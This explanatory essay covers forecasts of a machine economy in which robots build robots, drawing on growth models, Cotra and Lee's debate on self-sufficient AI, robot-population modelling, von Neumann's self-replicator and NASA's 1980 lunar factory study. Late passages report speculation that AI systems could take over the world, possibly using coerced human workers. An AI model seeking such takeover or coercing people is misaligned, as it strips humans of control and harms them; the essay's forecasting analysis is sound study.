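# An economy in which robots build better robots, and why its date is hard to forecast

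## The idea, and the economics it rests on

In a machine economy, machines do nearly all the work, including making more machines. No such economy exists. People still run factories, repair equipment, mine ore and design new models, and the number of people available to do this work roughly limits how much a country can produce. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether and when machines could take over all of this work, and how fast output would then grow. Forecasts of the date range from within ten years to more than a century away.

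The economic argument starts from a difference between capital and labour. Capital means the things people make in order to produce other things, such as machines, factories, power plants and chips. An economy can turn its output into more capital, as when steel mills and machine shops supply most of what goes into the next steel mill. It can't produce workers this way. New workers arrive only as fast as families raise children, each child takes nearly twenty years to become useful in a factory, and higher wages don't shorten that time.

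So extra machines eventually stand idle for lack of workers. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that a burst of factory building today would be pointless, because nobody would be free to staff the new plants or use the tools they made. By his figures, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. With a fixed workforce, there isn't much else worth doing with the output.

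### Two equations

The textbook version of the problem is

Y = Kᵃ L¹⁻ᵃ

where Y is output per year, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly output responds to capital. Economists usually put a at about a third. Double capital and labour together and output doubles. Double capital alone and output rises by only 26%, and each further doubling of capital adds another 26%. To double output with the same people, an economy needs eight times the machines. This is what economists mean by diminishing returns.

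Wear then brings growth to a halt. Suppose the economy reinvests 20% of its output in capital each year, while 5% of its capital wears out, and choose units so that L is 1. Once capital reaches 8, output is 2, and reinvestment and wear are both 0.4, so all reinvestment goes on repairs. Doubling the reinvested share to 40% would eventually raise output by about 41%, and then growth would stop again. Rich countries have kept growing by making each worker more effective. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025), a survey of growth models, puts that improvement at around 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

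Now suppose that machines can replace labour everywhere. Output becomes proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Trammell and Korinek give A a handy interpretation: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If s is the share of output that the economy reinvests and d is the share of capital that wears out each year, then capital grows at the rate

growth = sA − d

The formula no longer contains the number of people or K, so a large stock of machines grows at the same percentage rate as a small one, unlike in the first equation.

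If A = 0.5, s = 0.8 and d = 0.05, a hundred machines build the equivalent of fifty more in a year. Forty of those go back into production, five old machines wear out, and the stock grows at 35% a year. Because this growth is proportional to the existing stock, it is exponential. Its most convenient measure is the doubling time, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the continuous growth rate, or almost exactly two years here. Ten years at this pace would multiply the stock by 33. These numbers are illustrative, but Binder's estimate from American industrial data is similar, with a doubling roughly every year.

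Growth depends heavily on s, the share of output that is reinvested. With the same machines and a reinvested share of 20%, growth falls to 5% and the doubling time rises to fourteen years; at 10%, growth is zero. Replacing labour therefore helps growth in two ways. It stops the return on new machines from falling, which gives their owners a reason to reinvest most of what the machines make.

All of this can happen while people keep working. In the simplest version that Trammell and Korinek examine, human work still adds to output, as Y = AK + BL, where B is what a worker can produce. But BL stays constant or rises slowly while AK keeps doubling, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

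The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* stresses a standard technical objection to Y = AK, which is that the equation gives steady growth only if the exponent on K is exactly 1. If the exponent is even slightly lower, diminishing returns come back and growth eventually fades. If it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity in finite time. This is mathematically correct, but the economy can grow enormously before growth fades. In the worked example, with an exponent of 0.95, growth dies out only after capital has multiplied by about 10¹⁸, or sixty doublings. With an exponent of 0.7, it dies out after ten doublings, which would still leave the economy with a thousand times as many machines. So how far the exponent falls below 1 matters far more than whether it does. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources, the most obvious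 thing that machines can't copy, at under 5%, which would suggest an exponent near 0.95. They also warn that this share could rise as everything else became plentiful, so 0.95 may well be too high.

### Doing the work, making the machines, designing better ones

People who write about automation often run together three claims that have different consequences for growth.

"Machines do the work" means a machine can take over a person's job at a competitive price. This alone might not change the growth rate for long. If robots did all the cooking, driving and cleaning but only people could build robots, the supply of robots would depend on the number of robot builders, and the first equation would apply to the robot factories.

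"Machines make the machines" is the claim that removes the limit. It needs automation in a particular part of the economy: mining, metals, machinery, construction, power, chips. Binder accordingly regards the question of whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters as irrelevant to how fast industry could expand. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar point from theory. In one of their special cases people remain necessary for making consumer goods while capital copies itself freely; with capital growing at 35% a year and a equal to a third, consumption would grow at just under 12%. If capital and labour fit together more rigidly than that, consumption stays tied to improvements in human productivity, however fast the machines multiply. (Whether machines really could copy themselves, a problem that John von Neumann took up in the 1940s, is a matter of engineering, and the equation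 simply takes the answer for granted.)

"Machines design better machines" means that A itself rises. The worked example held A at 0.5, so a two-year doubling time doesn't require any invention. With invention, growth becomes faster than exponential. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next. The effect is less certain if AI takes over research while production still needs people. Growth might then speed up only for a while, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone could fail to bring about the transformation.

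### Hanson's growth papers

The economist Robin Hanson set out much of this between 1998 and 2001, though he was somewhat skeptical at first. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he applied the same formula, savings times return minus wear, to the world economy of 1995. He counted human skills as capital, put the reinvested share at 56%, the return at 15% and wear at 5%, and got growth of 3.4% a year, or a doubling in about twenty years. For the economy to double every year or two, some technology would have to raise the return on nearly every kind of investment at once. He doubted that a single invention could do that, since the slowest-improving input would hold back the rest.

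Hanson's next paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and roughly every fifteen years in the industrial economy of the time. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks. The evidence is thin, since there have been only a handful of jumps and prehistoric output is inferred from guesses about population. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss faster growth merely because nobody alive has seen it.

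Machine intelligence was a candidate for the broad technology that the first essay couldn't find, since nearly every kind of production uses labour. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson added it to a standard growth model. In the model, output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines that can replace them, and computers get cheaper every year. While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers; ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output. Eventually machine workers become cheap enough to earn back their cost. From then on, investors add them as fast as the demand for labour grows, and human wages fall along with the price of computers, though people who own capital can still get richer.

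Each input has an exponent, like a in the first equation: 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. Steady growth before the switch is

(technology growth + 0.25 × population growth + 0.02 × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

After the switch, labour becomes something that investors can buy at computer prices, so its 0.25 moves across to join the computers:

(technology growth + 0.27 × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

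Hanson assumed that technology grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The first three rows below are his results. The last two apply his formula to slower price declines.

| Who does the work | Computer prices | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 16 years |
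| Mostly machines (people keep 0.05 of the 0.25) | halve every 2 years | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines | halve every 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| Machines | halve every 4 years | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Machines | constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

As the bottom row shows, cheaper computers supply about nine-tenths of Hanson's 45%. Without them, switching to machine workers doesn't change steady growth, because his exponents on everything investors can reproduce add up to 0.77, so copying machines runs into diminishing returns fairly soon. Rapid growth comes from more machines in Y = AK, but almost entirely from cheaper ones in Hanson's model. Because the models reach similar doubling times for different reasons, their agreement is weaker support than it might look.

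Some of Hanson's assumptions make growth faster in his model. Nothing wears out, and new capital is ready the instant someone pays for it. Others make growth slower, above all the assumption that technology improves at a fixed pace however large the economy gets. When he let technology improve with production experience instead, cutting labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth kept accelerating and never settled at a steady rate. This is probably best taken as a warning that such models are very sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. He also checked that the result didn't depend on machines taking every job at once. In a version where they took over one type of job after another, they could go from a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years, given the same fall in computer prices, output per person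 growing at 22% a year, and a human advantage three times as large in the harder jobs as in the easier ones.

For a long time few economists pursued the subject. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, revived the idea of a loop in which more capital yields more output and so more capital. In 2025 and 2026 attention shifted from computers to factories. Davidson and Rose Hadshar coined "industrial explosion" for ever faster physical growth driven by robot factories that build robot factories. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, argued that the case for runaway improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Binder used the official tables of what American industries buy from one another to estimate a growth rate.

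As of October 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have produced original mathematical proofs. Binder expects an industrial explosion once AI can do all human cognitive work, but judges that current systems are not close to that. Humanoid robots in factories mostly load, carry and sort. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes robots that take 35 to 40 seconds to do a loading job that a skilled worker does in about 15. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, data collection or research. Even at a new Chinese plant with the slogan "robots build robots", the robots so far only assist with manufacturing, testing and storage (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*).

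## What it means for an economy not to depend on human numbers

Population independence means that the elasticity of output with respect to population is close to zero. This elasticity is the percentage by which output changes when the number of people changes by 1% and the stock of machines stays the same.

In the textbook equation, Y = Kᵃ L¹⁻ᵃ, the elasticity is 1 − a. If a is one third, losing 1% of the workforce immediately reduces output by about 0.67%. The loss grows to 1% in the long run, because lower output can't maintain as many machines.

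In Y = AK + BL, where machines can replace people, the elasticity is BL ÷ (AK + BL), the share of output that people produce. If machines produce 99 units in every 100, the elasticity is 0.01, and losing a tenth of the population would reduce output by 0.1%. If employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, the elasticity also equals labour's share of income. Statistical offices publish that share, so it can be used to estimate the elasticity, although it can mislead if people will pay extra for human-made things.

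Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains how an economy could get from the multiplying equation to the adding one. He assumes that computers (with machinery attached, where the job is physical) can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation. If a job takes a computer a thousand units of computation, a person who does that job frees a thousand units for something else, so people count as extra computation. In the simplest case, output is proportional to Q + C, where Q is the economy's computing capacity and C is the capacity needed to replace everyone's work. The elasticity is C ÷ (Q + C), which shrinks as Q grows but never reaches zero.

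Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all of today's computers together. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of between a million and a billion before the elasticity for eight billion people dropped below 1%. This estimate is very rough because it values a person at the raw computing power of a brain. Software might do the same job with far less computing power, or might not yet be able to do it at all.

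People can still work in such an economy. Restrepo stresses that a job that can be automated may not be worth automating, because the computing power may be more valuable elsewhere. He extends the argument to research, where, without AI, the pace of discovery depends in the long run on population growth. Once AI does all the essential scientific work, the pace depends on the growth of computing, and the economy could keep growing while the population shrinks.

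Steady automation doesn't guarantee a low elasticity, though. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), labour's share falls to zero only if machines take over new tasks fast enough relative to the growth of capital. If automation is somewhat slower, labour's share rises towards one, because machines accumulate while some tasks still need people.

### Why a near-zero elasticity isn't enough

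An elasticity describes small changes and can mislead about large ones. Suppose machines do everything except some awkward jobs that take ten million people, in a world of eight billion. If the population falls by 1%, other people fill the gaps and output doesn't change. Output might hold up even if the population fell by 99%, to eighty million, provided that enough of the survivors could do the jobs and get to them. In that case, the elasticity stays at zero until the population reaches ten million. Below that, output falls, and it stops when nobody is left.

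Conversely, if machines could barely maintain themselves without people, at a twentieth of normal output, the economy would survive human extinction but still depend on people for the other 95% of that output.

A near-zero elasticity is good enough for a country worried about falling birth rates, but not for someone asking whether AI could outlast humanity.

### Could the machines carry on alone?

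Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a milestone for that second purpose. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power plants that support it, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Doing this indefinitely would be demanding. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that the AIs could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those savings would run out. They would then have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations while repairing the old ones. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry, and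 perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. She thinks all this would take new science.

It would also require the robots to be already deployed. An AI system might be capable of running robots that build and maintain power plants while people still did that work by hand. If those people died, the AI would have the skill but not the robots, and the grid might fail before it could build them. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the Ethereum blockchain, had earlier suggested a similar definition of general AI that leaves out this problem. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, an AI meets his definition if, were all humans to vanish and the AI to be loaded into a robot body, it could continue civilisation by itself.

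Cotra prefers to include deployment, because she expects it to follow quickly. In her view AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers will race to automate themselves as soon as they can, and regulation, culture and physical obstacles will delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. This is probably the most contestable step in her reasoning. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in the magazine Asterisk, thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid prototype with the full range of human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. If he is right, a test of capability and a test of self-sufficiency could give answers a decade or more apart. (Cotra puts self-sufficiency at more likely than not within ten years; Lee's median is fifty.)

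*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, also covers weaker versions of the milestone, which differ in how many people an AI population would still need and how skilled they would have to be. A thousand semiconductor engineers are much harder to replace than a thousand people who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks tens of millions is more realistic, because the leftover jobs are scattered. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the remaining 1%, and the same is true of work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces everywhere else.

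Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the whole production chain and track how this number shrinks. The number seems more useful to measure than the yes-or-no milestone, because near the end nobody may be sure whether the milestone has passed. A few people would still be doing scattered jobs, and it might be unclear how hard they would be to replace.

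### How much output would survive without people

Later in 2026, again in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three milestones by how much output an industry would lose if people stopped working in it. Today, farming would lose all of its output despite its tractors, as would every other major industry. She calls an industry's AI adequate when this loss first drops below 100%, meaning that machines can produce at least a little by themselves.

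An economy reaches parity when losing its AIs would do more damage than losing its people. People might still be much better at some of the work, and losing them might still hurt a lot. The two losses need not add up to 100%. Farming would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without modern machinery and all of it without people, because the people and the machinery depend on each other.

Supremacy means that output would rise if people left. Chess has already reached this point, because a person who overrules a strong chess program can only make its play worse.

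An elasticity near zero would normally put an economy between parity and supremacy. For AI research, Cotra earlier defined "full automation" as the point at which firing all the technical staff of the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%. She admits that the 25% is arbitrary, but says that changing the definition can double or triple a short forecast.

Cotra applies the three milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, by which she means chips, chip factories, their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thought research was very close to adequacy and might have reached it, though her best guess was that research left entirely to AI agents would get stuck within weeks. Reaching adequacy in research would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to AIs that were barely adequate. Adequacy in AI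 production is close to bare self-sufficiency. Supremacy in production is well beyond that, and Cotra expects that AIs at that level would be able to take over the world easily.

### Counting robots

Another approach is to treat robots as a population and ask when they will overtake humanity. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) model this in *When will androids outnumber humans?* and separate three events that are easy to confuse: robots outnumbering people, robots sustaining their own production, and robots producing more than people do. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, human-run factories could build ten billion robots, and a small robot population could sustain itself.

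For self-sustaining production, their condition is

(r/d) exp(Ka) > 1

The letters K and a have new meanings in this formula. Here r is the number of new robots one robot helps to make in a year, d is the share of robots that retire each year, and a is the stock of robots in billions. K measures how much more or less productive each robot becomes as the stock grows. Since 1/d is the average working life, r/d is the number of successors a robot helps to make in its lifetime. A robot that lasts ten years and adds 0.13 robots a year leaves 1.3 successors, so the population grows. At 0.09 a year it leaves 0.9, and the population eventually disappears unless people keep building robots.

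With K at zero, this is the same condition as in Y = AK, where capital grows if sA is greater than d. The economy with a two-year doubling time had sA = 0.4 and d = 0.05, or eight successors per machine. If K isn't zero, whether the robot population grows depends on its size. With K at 0.1 and r/d at 0.8, the population shrinks if it is below about 2.2 billion, and robots multiply faster and faster above that. With K at −0.1 and r/d at 1.3, growth stops at about 2.6 billion.

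Zaccone and colleagues estimate when robots will outnumber people. They start with an estimate of about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and assume a billion in 2050, a figure from the bank Morgan Stanley. For the years in between, they copy the shape of a Morgan Stanley scenario for the United States. Their curve fits this path closely, but the path is itself a forecast, so the fit is not evidence that a billion humanoids will exist in 2050. For the human population, they use the United Nations projection, which peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

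Continuing the same curve to 2100 gives about four billion robots and ten billion people. Robots overtake people only if they also start to help make more robots, which adds to their growth. Nobody has data on this, so Zaccone and colleagues try out values:

| Extra growth from robots making robots | When robots match people in number |
|---|---|
| None | not by 2100 |
| 4% a year from 2050, weakening as robots multiply | about 2100 |
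| 4% a year from 2050, constant | about 2090 |
| 4% a year from 2050, strengthening as robots multiply | about 2083 |
| 27% a year from 2035, constant | 2050 |

The last row is a deliberately extreme stress test. Going from 10,000 robots to 9.7 billion in 25 years would require growth of 73.5% every year.

Zaccone and colleagues also ran 4,096 combinations of assumptions, varying robot numbers in 2025 and 2050, the year in which robots start making robots (2030 to 2050), how long robots last (5 to 20 years) and K. For robots to match people by 2100 without further help from human-run factories, each robot typically had to leave about 2.1 successors, with 95% of the combinations falling between 1.2 and 3.4. Robot lifetime had the largest effect on how many robots each one had to help make per year, while the number of robots in 2025 hardly mattered. A later start made the task easier because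 the assumed adoption curve supplies so many more robots by then, which suggests that much of the result comes from the curve. The researchers chose the ranges for the assumptions themselves, so the 95% isn't a probability.

Zaccone and colleagues conclude that the dates are very uncertain but the threshold is robust. The threshold is robust mostly because it is arithmetic, since any population grows if its members leave more than one successor each. It is harder to find out whether robots ever will. They acknowledge that their single number r combines mining, power, chips, components and assembly. A robot that helps to assemble two successors from human-made chips would pass the threshold but still be far from self-sufficient.

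The number of humanoids is also a poor measure of how much work machines do. If a humanoid did three times as much useful work in a year as a person, one billion of them would match three billion workers. Zaccone and colleagues include this difference in productivity in their condition for robots to dominate output, but they don't estimate it because good data on what humanoids can produce is lacking. They also leave out software, self-driving vehicles and ordinary industrial robot arms, which could do most of the work in a machine economy with very few humanoids.

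### A factory with no workers

A robot factory could have no workers of its own and still depend on people, if people help produce the motors, chips and electricity it buys. If parts and power make up 70% of its costs, and half of that money ends up paying miners, technicians and lorry drivers further up the supply chain, then 35% of the factory's costs still pay for human work. If those people stopped working, the factory would stop as soon as it ran out of parts.

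The AI industry has the same problem. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, asked how anyone could separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy, when someone also has to mine the ores and handle the logistics. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably take over these jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Either way, self-sufficient AI would also need machines to do much of the work of ordinary industry, so nobody can judge whether AI is self-sufficient from the chip factories alone.

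### AI in charge, with human hands

AI could run an economy that still depended heavily on human numbers. Lee thinks an AI could make all the high-level decisions and direct human workers through earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything. He doubts that people would put up with this, and hopes they wouldn't. Workers' skill would matter much less in such an economy, because the AI would supply it. But if workers were scarce, a plague that killed a tenth of them would cut output much as it would today.

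Cotra thinks AI systems might effectively take over the world while still depending on people for important physical jobs. She also points out that once AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people, volunteers or coerced workers might be enough. People who worry about an AI takeover therefore have little reason to wait until AIs are self-sufficient before acting.

### No workers, but human customers and owners

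Now suppose that machines need no workers at all, but people still own them and buy what they make. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) uses a simple model to show how odd this could look. Machines build machines, and their number grows without any human work. People enjoy machine-made goods, K, and also some human-made ones, L, such as live concerts. Their satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

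Machine-made goods can add up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one, so the taste for human work is mild. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, and the supply of human work stays fixed. If L is 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to buyers, human work accounts for 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

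This economy doesn't depend on human numbers to produce robots, chips and power plants, even though nearly everything people pay for comes from human performers. Physical output is the relevant measure for a machine economy because it determines whether machines can go on multiplying. A high labour share would therefore not show that the economy depends on human numbers.

Forethought doubts that labour's share would stay high in practice. Land and other resources would remain scarce too, and governments might keep buying machine-made weapons to stay ahead of one another. People's time is also limited, so if machine-made entertainment were good enough, many might not go to a concert even if it were free.

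Owners matter in a different way, because they decide how much of the output goes back into production. A single owner who never tired of accumulating could keep the economy growing, but it would stagnate under a million owners if they spent nearly everything on themselves.

Until now, the need for workers has limited how much owners of capital could gain. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that when there are too few workers to use the hammers, hammers lose value and labor becomes more valuable. Robots that replaced workers would remove this limit, and people who had lived on wages would need another income to remain customers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests giving them a small share of the fast-growing output. Governments and owners would decide whether to do this, but the robots could keep multiplying either way.

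## Whether machines can make every part of themselves

The growth equation and the successor threshold both assume that machines can build more machines without human help. Many people have doubted that this is possible even in principle. One objection is that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds, so each generation would be simpler than its parent. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

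### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in a lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which appeared in print in 1951. He imagined a machine in a reservoir where loose parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. The machine consists of:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it;
- a copier, which duplicates any description;
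- a controller, which starts the constructor and the copier in turn;
- a stored description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a second constructor, copier and controller from loose parts. This new machine can't do anything yet, because it has no description. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. Both machines are now complete, and each can repeat the process.

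The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions for building a second machine and once as an object to copy into that machine. Without the copy, the second machine could not reproduce. Copying the description also avoids an infinite regress. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe.

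The complexity objection fails because a constructor can build something larger than itself if it has a longer description to follow. Von Neumann did think that very simple machines could build only machines simpler than themselves, and that self-copying becomes possible above some minimum level of complexity, which he did not estimate.

Living cells turned out to work in a similar way. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) match the constructor with ribosomes, which build proteins, and the copier with the enzymes that duplicate DNA. The DNA is the description, which the cell both reads and copies. They also explain that if the description includes an additional machine, the constructor builds that too. A self-copying factory could therefore also make useful goods.

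Von Neumann later worked out a rigorous version for patterns on a grid of cells. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working example, which he and R. Nobili completed in 1994. The example shows that the logic is sound, but it is weak evidence about whether factories could copy themselves, because a pattern on a grid doesn't have to mine or refine anything.

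The reservoir has the same weakness, since it supplies finished parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives an extreme case: a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise complete twin could reproduce very easily. Whether a machine can copy itself therefore depends on what it gets from outside, and for real machines, making the parts is most of the difficulty.

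### From one machine to a whole industry

No single machine has to do all this. A furnace can cast parts for lathes, lathes can cut parts for robot arms, and robot arms can assemble more furnaces, lathes and arms. As Freitas and Merkle point out, a factory that makes and assembles everything in it can copy itself even if none of its machines can copy itself alone. Industry already does this with people's help, since workers and older machines made every machine now in use.

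Georg von Tiesenhausen and a colleague argued that a finite set of machines can make every part of all existing machines, because those machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts and one machine can often make several kinds. Freitas and Gilbreath repeat this argument. It is true but not very informative about how many kinds of machine such an industry would need, because the set could be enormous.

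The number of kinds of parts a factory must make to reproduce itself depends on how many new kinds its tools add. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of parts, and the tools for making each kind require x new kinds on average. Those new parts need tools too, so the total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − x) when x is below 1. That comes to 2,000 kinds if x is 0.5 and 10,000 if x is 0.9. If x is 1 or more, the list never ends. Reusing standard parts keeps x low. For comparison, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts a modern jet aircraft at more than 200,000 unique parts.

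Freitas and Gilbreath wrote in 1982 that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. Cotra's recent request for a map of the AI production chain suggests this hasn't changed much.

A nearly automatic robot factory can still depend on people and on parts made elsewhere. According to Freitas and Merkle, the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant in January 1981 where robots made other robots, with nobody present for one or two shifts out of three. Fanuc planned to have about 100 supervisors. The plant lost money and eventually closed. In its 1998 successor, a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots from parts that it doesn't make. In 2004, when Freitas and Merkle surveyed the field, factories still relied on people for maintenance, troubleshooting and awkward assembly jobs such as routing bundles of wires.

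### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how that a group of machines can supply for itself. Each component of closure can fail separately:

- **Parts:** a factory that makes motors but buys bearings lacks full closure in parts.
- **Materials:** a factory that makes bearings from purchased steel lacks closure in materials.
- **Energy:** the machines must build enough generating capacity for their copies as well as for themselves.
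- **Know-how:** the machines must control every process and deal with faults. A factory that human operators run by remote control could make all its own parts and still fail here.

Quantity and speed matter as well. A factory that needs a hundred bearings a day but can make only ten still has a gap. With complete closure, the machines would still take in sunlight and ore, but they would have to collect and process these themselves.

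A machine added to make a missing part often needs other things the factory can't make. A machine that grinds bearings, for example, needs its own motors, abrasives and measuring instruments. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore describe closure as a cycle of redesign in which designers list what the factory can't make, add machines to make it, then check what those machines need.

### NASA's lunar factory

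The most detailed early attempt to design such a system came from a ten-week study that NASA held in the summer of 1980. A workshop the year before had considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of equipment. An ordinary factory would have taken 6,000 years, and a self-copying one less than twenty. According to Freitas and Merkle, the summer study's leaders still meant to avoid full self-replication because they considered it too controversial. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, joined the discussions in the third week and insisted on it. Four participants, including Freitas, formed a separate team to work on it.

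The team designed a 100-tonne "seed" that would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig up soil, and paving robots would melt some of it with focused sunlight to make a floor. Chemical plants would extract useful elements, a workshop would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and other robots would assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells.

The team assumed that the seed could make its own mass in machinery in a year, then compared this assumption with rough estimates for each component. The estimates totalled 63 to 146 tonnes, with power needs of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle. In their growth table, they also count each working year as two calendar years. On that basis, simple doubling would give 512 factories after twenty calendar years, producing 51,200 tonnes a year. If all existing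 machines could cooperate on each new copy, output would reach about 1.2 million tonnes a year by then.

The team calculated closure only for materials, by asking how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element it needed. The answer depends heavily on the list of elements:

| What the machines contain | Number of elements | Kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery |
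|---|---|---|
| The lunar seed's simplified materials | 18 | 45 |
| Typical non-fuel resources that people use | 28 | 1,631 |
| The materials of American industry | 84 | 2,984 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough to reach 90% closure. The last few elements are scarce, so obtaining them means processing far more soil. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to make 90–95% of the mass on the Moon and import the rest. The imported items, which engineers call vitamin parts, might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Gilbreath also cite earlier studies that arrived at 90–96% for space factories not designed to copy themselves.

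Nobody built the seed. The team had proposed to work toward it through a series of demonstrations on Earth. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to build another to show that it could also reproduce. Later systems would make other products, then work from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from soil and ore. NASA's leadership changed in 1981, and the new leaders declined to fund the plan. The new Chinese plant where robots help make robots doesn't seem to have passed the first test.

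### What the missing 5% costs

Suppose a 100-tonne seed can make 95% of its own mass and imports the other 5%. After ten doublings there are 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 tonnes of machinery. Of the 102,300 tonnes added, 5,115 tonnes are imported, about fifty times the mass of the original seed.

This still greatly reduces how much has to be shipped. But imports have to grow as fast as the machines do. The first doubling needs only 5 tonnes, and the tenth needs 2,560. If the outside supplier can't keep up, exponential growth stops. The last column below shows what happens if imports can't exceed 100 tonnes a year.

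| Closure by mass | Imports over ten doublings | Most machinery that 100 tonnes of imports can support |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes a year |
| 95% | 5,115 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes a year |
| 99% | 1,023 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes a year |
| 99.9% | 102 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes a year |

On Earth the imports would come from industries where people still work, so even a very large group of machines with 99% closure would depend on the number of human workers.

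Mass is a sensible measure for a Moon base, because rockets have to lift everything the base imports, but it can be badly misleading elsewhere. If a 60-kilogram robot contains 60 grams of chips, a factory that makes everything except the chips has 99.9% closure by mass but can't finish a single working robot. Making the chips too would take a chip plant and the industries that supply its machines and very pure chemicals. For population independence, the hours of human work that go into the missing parts would be a better measure than their weight.

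Closure can also rise gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* models a lunar industry whose first machines can make only part of what they need. People operate them remotely at first, and over about twenty years the industry becomes able to make the rest and run itself. The total mass landed on the Moon could be as little as 12 tonnes. Depending on the assumptions, the industry ends up with from 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. A machine economy on Earth would probably develop in this way too, with the advantage that ordinary industry nearby could supply the parts the machines couldn't make.

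### Hands or brains

All these designs need robots that can do the work, and people disagree about what current robots lack. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee argues that robots' bodies aren't good enough, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely in many directions. Lee says dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

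Clara Collier, the moderator, summarised an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks as arguing that the sensors that could record the signals behind human dexterity don't exist yet, so AI systems have no good data from which to learn touch. She also gave the usual reply, that robots might compensate with other sensors, as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar.

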